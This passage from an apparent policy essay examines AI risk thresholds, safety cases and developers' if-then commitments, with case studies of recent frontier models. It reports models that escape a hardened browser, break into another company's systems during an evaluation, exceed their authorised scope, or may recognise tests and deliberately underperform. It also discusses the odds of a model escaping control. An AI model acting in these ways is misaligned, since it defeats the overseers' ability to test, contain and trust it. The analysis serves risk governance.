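Suppose its safeguards keep 96 percent of the groups from getting any useful help. The best estimate is now

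0.002 × 0.04 = 0.00008,

or 1 in 12,500, and the model passes. On average it would cause 0.4 deaths a year. But the developer can't be sure of the 4 percent either, and the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. The lowest and highest values for both steps give

5 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000, and

50 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

The estimates at the two steps are each uncertain by a factor of 10, so the result is uncertain by a factor of 100. The model's risk could be anywhere from one-twentieth of the limit to five times the limit. If the estimate of how much the model helps each group were similarly uncertain, the range would widen to a factor of 1,000.

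Both steps are unlikely to be at their worst at once, so analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This example assumes that the two steps are independent and that the number of groups is as likely to be between 5 and 10 as between 20 and 40, with the same pattern for the safeguards. Under these assumptions, 90 percent of the results fall between about 1 in 97,000 and 1 in 4,100, and about a quarter of all results exceed the limit. The average is about 1 in 13,000, so the model would pass if the regulator compared averages with the limit, as the American nuclear regulator does. It would fail if the regulator required 95 percent confidence that the risk was under the limit.

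However, the two steps may not be independent. When more groups are active, they may also share more ways around the safeguards. If the estimate for each step stays the same but the two values always rise and fall together, about a third of the results exceed the limit. The average rises to about 1 in 9,300, so the model now fails even on the average. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on quantifying risk tends to neglect such dependencies.

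### What analysts have estimated so far

Nuclear analysts calculate many of their probabilities by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that this doesn't work for AI because nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates. Its developer can also change its behaviour by retraining it, and the system may fail in ways no engineer anticipated.

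In the adapted method, assessors work through a list of the system's features: what it can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. They trace paths to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. For each path, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each spanning a factor of ten, for example, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the bands into a report card.

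Bands fairly reflect how little anyone knows, but they don't always show whether a path is under the limit. A path in the band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, for example, could be above or below a limit of 1 in 30,000. A regulator who expects estimates in bands would do better to set the limit at the edge of one.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has made one of the first attempts to quantify every step for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sets out nine scenarios, from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario, the yearly damage in dollars is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success causes. The team first used case studies and statistics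 on past attacks to estimate these four factors for a world without useful AI, and had an expert review each scenario.

Estimating what AI adds was harder, because no data link a model's test scores to the number of successful attacks. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The team took test tasks of increasing difficulty from two collections, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, the experts estimated how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve it. Each expert had to give about 50 best guesses, each with a range and a confidence level. They then discussed their answers and reasons and estimated again, using a version of the Delphi method.

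The process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the team replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model prompted to play five different specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. A hypothetical model that could solve every task in both collections increased it further. None of the four factors was the main cause across the scenarios.

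In the other two scenarios, the estimated damage fell. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the model had also given narrower ranges than the original estimates, which can lower an average by itself. If an attack usually costs $1 million but costs $100 million one time in ten, the average is $10.9 million. An estimator who leaves out the rare case gets an average of only $1 million. This is a serious weakness in estimating catastrophic risk, where rare cases matter most.

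For the ransomware scenario, the team had estimates from both human experts and a language model. The model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70 percent lower. As a result, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the model's. If a regulator had set a limit between the two, whether the AI system was under it would have depended on which estimate the regulator used.

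The human experts also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities and the hardest tasks. One gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently overlooking that estimate, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to one factor. The average of their combined results was higher than three quarters of the results, so a few very high values dominated it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the comparisons between risks can be useful. They also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't respond. Even with perfect data, their calculation would therefore give the risk before safeguards, while a limit normally applies to the risk that remains after them.

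One alternative is to ask the experts directly for the total damage. An expert can then account for how very profitable attacks attract more attackers and make victims spend more on defence, which simply multiplying separate factors leaves out. But two experts who give different totals may have imagined different attacks, and nobody can see which step they disagree about. It seems best to collect both kinds of estimate and investigate any large gap between them.

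Analysts have to rely even more on expert opinion when they estimate the risk of biological attacks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), they have little history and mostly hypothetical scenarios to work from, while cybersecurity experts have decades of incident data.

Broad questions produce numbers that are hard to combine. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered 24 areas of risk. In 18 of them, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more if current trends continue. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

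1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85.

If they were mostly different descriptions of the same few events, the total could be little more than 10 percent. The answers are consistent with both totals. The answers also combine a loss that a rich country could absorb with the death of a million people, so a regulator couldn't compare either total with a limit on deaths.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current method. This matters legally because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. Two developers could use methods whose estimates differ by a factor of ten and both claim to have complied.

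### Why a clean record proves little

A regulator who distrusts all these estimates could wait and count catastrophes instead. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 per system-year, meaning one AI system in use for one year, and no catastrophe has happened yet. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in *n* system-years would be about

e^(−*n*/100,000).

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit takes about 300,000 system-years without a catastrophe. With 100 systems in use, that is 3,000 years. At the same confidence level, ten years without a catastrophe across 50 systems would only rule out rates above about 1 in 170 a year.

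A developer cannot shorten the test by running many copies of its model at once. Ten million copies would collect 300,000 years of experience in eleven days, but if each were allowed a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, together they would cause an average of 100 catastrophes a year. To keep the total risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, each copy's limit would have to be 1 in a trillion, and showing that the copies met it would again take 300,000 years, even with all ten million running. The copies also share the same flaws, so they are not independent trials. Developers keep replacing their models, and a clean record is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

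Counting works much better for single steps that testers can repeat. If they try 3,000 times to get past a safeguard and never succeed, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, provided their attempts resemble those of real attackers. Such a test can reduce the uncertainty about safeguards in the worked example. But even if it established that exactly 4 percent of groups get through, the added risk could still be anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000, because no test measures how many groups want to carry out an attack.

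### Turning a risk threshold into a capability threshold

Developers can test a system's abilities before release, so a regulator may prefer to work backwards from the limit to the abilities that would push the risk above it. Koessler and colleagues describe three steps: set the risk threshold, build a risk model, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable.

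In the worked example, the limit is 1 in 10,000 and there are twenty groups. Without safeguards, the most a model may add to each group's chance of success is

0.0001 ÷ 20 = 0.000005,

or 1 in 200,000. With safeguards that let 4 percent of the groups through, it may add 25 times as much, or 1 in 8,000. This gives two capability thresholds. A model that adds less than 1 in 200,000 needs no safeguards against this scenario, and one that adds between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 8,000 needs these safeguards. The developer must withhold a more capable model or protect it better.

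Testers can't measure a change of 1 in 200,000 in a terrorist group's chance of success, so experts have to estimate which test result corresponds to it. They might judge, for example, that a model adds about that much once it can solve 30 percent of a set of difficult laboratory problems. SaferAI's experts had to make judgments of this kind without any data linking test scores to real attacks. A rule such as "add safeguards at 30 percent" looks exact because it omits the uncertainty in the judgments behind it.

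The conversion also loses information about the world outside the model. If the number of groups rises from 20 to 100, the risk rises fivefold, but the model's test score and the threshold stay the same. The regulator would have to repeat the calculation regularly and lower the threshold to match. Koessler and colleagues list other factors that a capability threshold leaves out, including how skilled and willing the malicious users are and how well society is prepared.

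Setting a separate threshold for each ability can also allow too much total risk. Suppose a developer sets thresholds for five abilities, each at the level where that ability alone would pose the maximum permitted risk. A model just under all five thresholds could pose nearly five times that risk, or more if the abilities reinforce one another. Murray and colleagues say testers can easily miss this reinforcement when they assess each ability in isolation.

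A capability threshold can also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. Still, a threshold derived from an explicit risk model has an advantage over one a company simply chose, because critics can find the assumption they disagree with and recalculate.

### Objections to the estimates

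A risk model includes only the scenarios its developers thought of. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes this criticism of five AI companies' safety policies. The three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the views are their own. They think the companies treat a list of foreseeable dangers as if it were complete. They add that against an opponent that is good at finding gaps, a defence that covers 99 percent of the weak points may succeed only 1 percent of the time.

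Collman and colleagues still want companies to estimate the chance that they have failed to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous ability, even if the first estimate is a guess. In the worked example, if the analysts guess that scenarios missing from their list add half as much risk as the one they modelled, the total rises from 1 in 12,500 to about 1 in 8,300, and the model fails. Leaving this term out amounts to setting it at zero, which is harder to defend than a half. But nobody can check the guess, and if it is much larger than everything else in the calculation, the guess alone determines whether the model passes.

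The November 2026 article in Breakthrough Journal criticizes speculative scenarios, using the example of a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of whether AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few working warheads. It considered extinction through climate change plausible because AI might secretly produce huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The critics ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

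This is a good objection to RAND's reasoning as the critics describe it, and it shows why analysts should use the same assumptions in every scenario. It is a weaker objection to risk models in general, because the critics could find the inconsistency only once RAND had written its assumptions down. Murray and colleagues likewise defend publishing uncertain numbers because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree. But other people may quote the final figure without the assumptions or the range. A developer that reports only "1 in 12,500" in the worked example is hiding both, and a regulator could refuse to accept an estimate without its range.

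Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) uses the first atomic bomb as a model for investigating an extreme possibility. In 1942, physicists including Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski studied the runaway reaction that Compton worried about. They compared two known processes and calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it. AI developers should investigate their worst fears just as seriously, but they have no comparable physical law to calculate from and have to predict what a system will do in situations nobody has tried.

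Tests are the main evidence for such predictions, and they can overstate or understate the risk. The critics in Breakthrough Journal point out that the most alarming incidents happened in training or in tests designed to push models to their limits, in some cases with standard safeguards switched off. They think people have wrongly taken these incidents as evidence of how released products behave. Collman and colleagues worry that tests will understate the risk. A test shows only what testers managed to get a model to do, so it gives a lower bound on the model's abilities. They also expect that highly capable models will be able to underperform deliberately.

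A model that recognises tests would undermine the calculation from 3,000 clean trials, which assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, and that such a model would cause serious harm in 1 of every 100 real tasks of a certain kind. The overall chance of harm per task is then at least

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

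or 1 in 2,000. Another 3,000 clean trials of the same sort would hardly lower it, because a model that recognises the test would pass those too. To reduce the 5 percent, testers need a different kind of evidence, such as tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work or a way to inspect its internal processes.

### Safety cases

When the estimated risk ranges from twenty times under the limit to five times over it, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A regulator who must show that the model is dangerous will probably fail, and so will a developer who must show that it is safe. A safety case puts the burden on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

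The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't reach the internet during training. The developer could support this by showing that the computers have no outside connection, that a second barrier would hold if someone connected them by mistake, and that a skilled team tried to break out and failed. An inspector can check each of these without estimating how many terrorists there are.

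A safety case still needs a standard for "safe enough". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes this to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, but that leaves the limit undefined. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because it isn't meant to cover every scenario or estimate how likely and severe the harms are. They would use the risk model as evidence within the safety case. In the five industries they compared, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, regulators combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Touzet and colleagues think AI needs both too, but that developers can't yet give strong guarantees about systems whose workings they don't understand.

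OpenAI has begun to adopt the method. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

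According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require someone from another team to look for weaknesses in the safety case, assess the risk independently and write a dissenting report. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time. The company must also have a plan for pausing all affected training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. Under the guidelines, staff should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

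The dissenting report is a useful check on motivated reasoning, since its author is supposed to find reasons to stop. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's new processes included safety cases by 18 November, and a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use and from there to the public. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the company still decides whether its own argument is good enough. British nuclear operators also write their own safety cases, but an outside regulator judges whether they are adequate.

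## Developers' if-then commitments compared with red lines

AI developers have written many rules for themselves, including OpenAI's internal vetoes on training runs. Most of the rules about catastrophic harm are if-then commitments, in which the developer promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, it will have specified safeguards in place or stop work. Unlike a red line, which forbids something outright, an if-then commitment allows the developer to go ahead under set conditions.

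### How a commitment works

Take a developer that worries about biological weapons. Its commitment would work roughly like this:

1. It names an ability that could lead to mass deaths, such as guiding somebody with an undergraduate science degree through making a known pathogen.
2. It tests each new model for that ability, preferably while its models are still some way short of it, so that there is time to prepare.
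3. If a model has the ability, or the developer can't rule it out, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready or don't work, the developer delays the release. If the model would be dangerous even inside the company, it also stops development.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes if-then commitments as two thresholds in sequence. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An "enabling capability threshold" is an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the developer may continue once it has added those safeguards. Testers can measure the ability fairly directly,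 but deciding whether the safeguards are good enough is much harder, because somebody has to decide how many attackers may get through. That decision amounts to a risk threshold, even if nobody writes it down as a number.

### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a guide to the idea that month, and OpenAI published its own framework later that year.

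At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This commitment resembles a red line, except that each company chose its own thresholds and so decided how strict its promise would be. By June 2025, more than a dozen developers had published frameworks, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that these developers share no standard numerical definition of the catastrophes they want to prevent.

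Holden Karnofsky described the general form of these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One of his examples was a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. He thought developers could prepare for such a model without slowing down before it existed, and that people who disagreed about when it would arrive could still agree on what to do when it did.

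Anthropic's policy had much the same form until February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

### Why developers test for capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents the industry's argument for capability thresholds. The Forum considers compute too crude a proxy for danger, and risk too hard to estimate for now. Aviation regulators can use risk thresholds because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither, and they would also have to settle difficult questions about which trade-offs society should accept. The Forum considers capability thresholds an effective compromise, although it concedes that they can miss how people will use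 a system after its release.

The Forum represents the companies that must follow these thresholds, so it has an interest in the answer. But Koessler and colleagues, who are not an industry body, also wanted capabilities to be the main trigger for safeguards. The argument is a good one for the trigger, but it doesn't show that a developer can do without a limit on risk when deciding whether to release the model. By then the developer already knows about the capability and has to judge what harm remains likely.

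Some developers start from the harm instead. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum describes the approach, the company names outcomes that must not happen and scenarios that could lead to them. It then tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that helps a terrorist as much as a rival's model does would pass.

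### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so some details in the OpenAI column may change.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
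|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; AI in high-stakes settings that could commit sabotage; automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
| Required safeguard | A company plan for each trigger, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, before release at High and also during development at Critical | Protection against model theft, and a safety case before general release |
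| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and a trust | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group and under a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Exceptions | No unconditional duty to follow the industry recommendations; duties to delay depend on competitors | May relax requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Treats some measures as recommendations whose value depends on wide adoption |
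| Stated probability of harm | None | None | None |

OpenAI specifies a severity (the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but not a likelihood, and a risk threshold needs both. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

### The frameworks against the red-line tests

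A red line must be set before the model's scores are known, name a harm or a forbidden act, leave the judgment to someone other than the developer, and allow no exceptions.

All three companies define the abilities they worry about in advance, which is useful, but they are less specific about what happens next. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then make it safe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind likewise have to judge whether safeguards are sufficient after they know what the model can do. This reverses the usual order of risk management. In the process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the risk.

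The triggers in if-then commitments are capabilities, which serve as proxies for harm. Developers assess the harm itself later, usually in words rather than numbers. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000, a 500-fold difference, so the risk could rise a great deal without making such a claim false.

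None of the companies lets an outsider decide, though Anthropic comes closest. If one of its risk reports covers a model past the company's automated research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version and publish an assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first, and the reviewers, who have 30 days to comment, can't block anything. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

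The companies also fail the test on exceptions, mostly because they allow exceptions in response to competitors. OpenAI does attach conditions to its exception. It would have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions would limit abuse, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

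### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level, and on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed.

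OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it.

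OpenAI treated its definition as a trigger that required safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. It concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and the release of Astra complied with its rules as OpenAI interpreted them. If the definition had been a red line, OpenAI could not have released Astra, however good the safeguards were.

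The April 2025 framework also calls for OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August restarted a large training run it had held back for longer. Outsiders have no good way to judge whether these pauses count as the halt the framework calls for, because OpenAI has not published the standard that Critical safeguards had to meet.

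Some of OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards is encouraging. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick the model, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI left tempting targets in the security systems around very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of the trials where it had instructions to develop attacks, and Astra never did. That could mean Astra is better behaved or that it recognises the trap more easily.

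Better safeguards don't necessarily mean less risk, because the model is also more capable. Astra let through 8.5 percent of the trick requests and its predecessor 41 percent, a fall of almost five times. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each request that gets through to Astra is ten times as likely to end in a serious attack. Then the risk would change by a factor of

10 × 0.085 ÷ 0.41 = 2.1,

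so it would roughly double. OpenAI has further layers of protection that this leaves out, including classifiers that watch for misuse and monitoring that can stop a task. But a limit on risk would require the company to carry out some calculation of this kind, and its framework does not.

OpenAI also had a good reason to share Astra, because defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. The company planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. A red line on the ability would have denied it to defenders too. A red line on conduct could avoid this, for example by forbidding developers to offer the general public a system that writes working attacks on unknown flaws in critical systems. Outside testers could check compliance by trying to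 make the public version write such attacks.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

No capability threshold required this decision. OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas staying within scope depends on what it tends to do. The requirement for adequate safeguards could have led to the same decision. If GPT-6.1 Astra is at least as capable as its predecessor, it is also at the Critical level, and OpenAI must then protect against unauthorised actions. But the company has published no figure for how often a model may exceed its scope, so managers who wanted to release the model could have argued that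 monitoring would catch most of the failures.

OpenAI therefore reached a stricter result for GPT-6.1 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, mainly through its own judgment. That judgment may well have been right, but relying on it leaves OpenAI free to decide differently next time on similar evidence, which a red line would not.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, the company judged that the model had passed one threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. The two thresholds differ in whom the model helps and with what.

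A model passes the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's policy then calls for its ASL-3 protections: filters at least as robust as the company's original ones, controls on who may be exempt from the filters, continual searches for ways around them, and security against theft.

The higher threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. It applies to help for a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do work for which they would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. Anthropic would then extend its protections to more uses of the model and share with policymakers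 the most worrying routes to an attack.

If a model crosses only the lower of the two thresholds, the developer adds filters and then releases it. A red line at the lower threshold would have kept Opus 5.5 off the market. That would have been excessive if the filters work, since a terrorist who can't get an answer gains little from the model's knowledge, but right if enough people can get around them. The threshold alone doesn't show how well the filters work.

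A model can also increase risk substantially while staying below the higher threshold. Suppose a model raises a team's chance of producing a novel pathogen from 1 percent to 5 percent by speeding up the routine work, but the team still needs a specialist for the hardest steps. The model stays below the threshold because it does not replace the specialist.

Anthropic's plans at the higher threshold are also weaker than what it thinks safety would require. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. This would probably require security at about level 4 on a RAND Corporation scale, enough to stop most operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Nuclear regulators similarly describe the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, and they can enforce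 that requirement. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow its own recommendation unless competitors do.

### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to mark the point where AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a measure of progress normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

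In August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR checked the unredacted report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

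METR's later estimate was even less decisive, at roughly a factor of 2 with a range from about 1.3 to 3, as the blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Developers prefer capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but a threshold of 2 is little help in making a yes-or-no decision when the true value could be well below or well above it.

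On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the company's view, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because, as Zinner points out, by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research that produced it is already over.

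Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan includes ambitious security research; central logs of all critical development work, searched for threats by AI systems; systematic tests of its models' behaviour; and risk reports with outside review. It also includes a programme that finds more ways around Anthropic's safeguards than outside bug hunters do. Anthropic had already completed this part on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). These measures are useful, but none of them depends on showing that the risk is below a limit.

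Outsiders can check only part of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other companies how to go faster. This serious concern is a reason to give the full evidence to a regulator that can keep secrets and has the power to act on it.

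### Marginal risk and competitors

When developers judge the risk that remains after safeguards, they often prefer to count only marginal risk, the risk their model adds to a chosen baseline. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a company with a fixed baseline may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline, which includes the models already available, avoids this problem but can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", the slippery slope that Raman and colleagues worry about.

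Anthropic compares its models with both a fixed baseline and other companies' AI. For novel weapons, the baseline is a world with only the best AI of 2023, so later models from competitors don't make the threshold harder to cross. When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, it may argue that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' AI unavoidably poses. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

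The case for moving baselines is strongest for misuse. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, but one company's safeguards let through 4 percent of would-be attackers and the other's let through half. Most attackers will use the second model. If the first company withdraws its model, it loses its customers and the public gains very little.

Loss of control is different. An attacker needs only one model, but each developer's model could escape separately. Suppose company A's model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control with catastrophic results, and company B's has a 2 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

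1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.03,

or about 3 percent. If A stops, it falls to 2 percent. A can justify going ahead only if its presence cuts B's risk roughly in half, for example through safety research that B adopts or laws that A helps to pass.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore commits to delay a model that passes the automated research threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, it has to match them. It has no duty to delay in a close race with careless competitors,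 which is probably the most dangerous case, although it says it would strongly consider pausing.

The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes the company for no longer promising to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another developer has released one first. GovAI, a research institute, is less critical in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about the constraints of competition is better than making a promise the company wouldn't keep, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both have a point, because governments can learn from an honest exception what a company won't do by itself, but the exception doesn't protect anyone when it applies.

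### What commitments do well

Commitments still have advantages that would be hard to get from a ban. A developer can start testing for dangerous abilities now, with existing tools, without waiting for a reliable estimate of how many terrorists will try to use its model. The tests may be imprecise near a threshold, as METR found with automated research, but they can clearly show that a large model built only for translation can't design a pathogen. The developer can then release that model without delay, whereas a ban based on training compute might have blocked it.

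Commitments also give a company's staff a reason to build safeguards before a dangerous model exists, since the company will otherwise have to delay a product. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 for outperforming its bug hunters and met it about three months early. Without a public goal, the company might have put more profitable projects ahead of that work.

Developers can also adopt if-then commitments without waiting for a law, and the frameworks spread from one company to more than a dozen in under two years. Amodei attributes this kind of imitation partly to recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few such conversations the other companies become much more interested in it. This works when a company would rather adopt a practice than lose good engineers. It is unlikely to persuade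 a company to give up its most profitable model while a competitor sells a similar one, and a voluntary commitment does not bind a developer that never made it.

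## Red lines in law and international proposals

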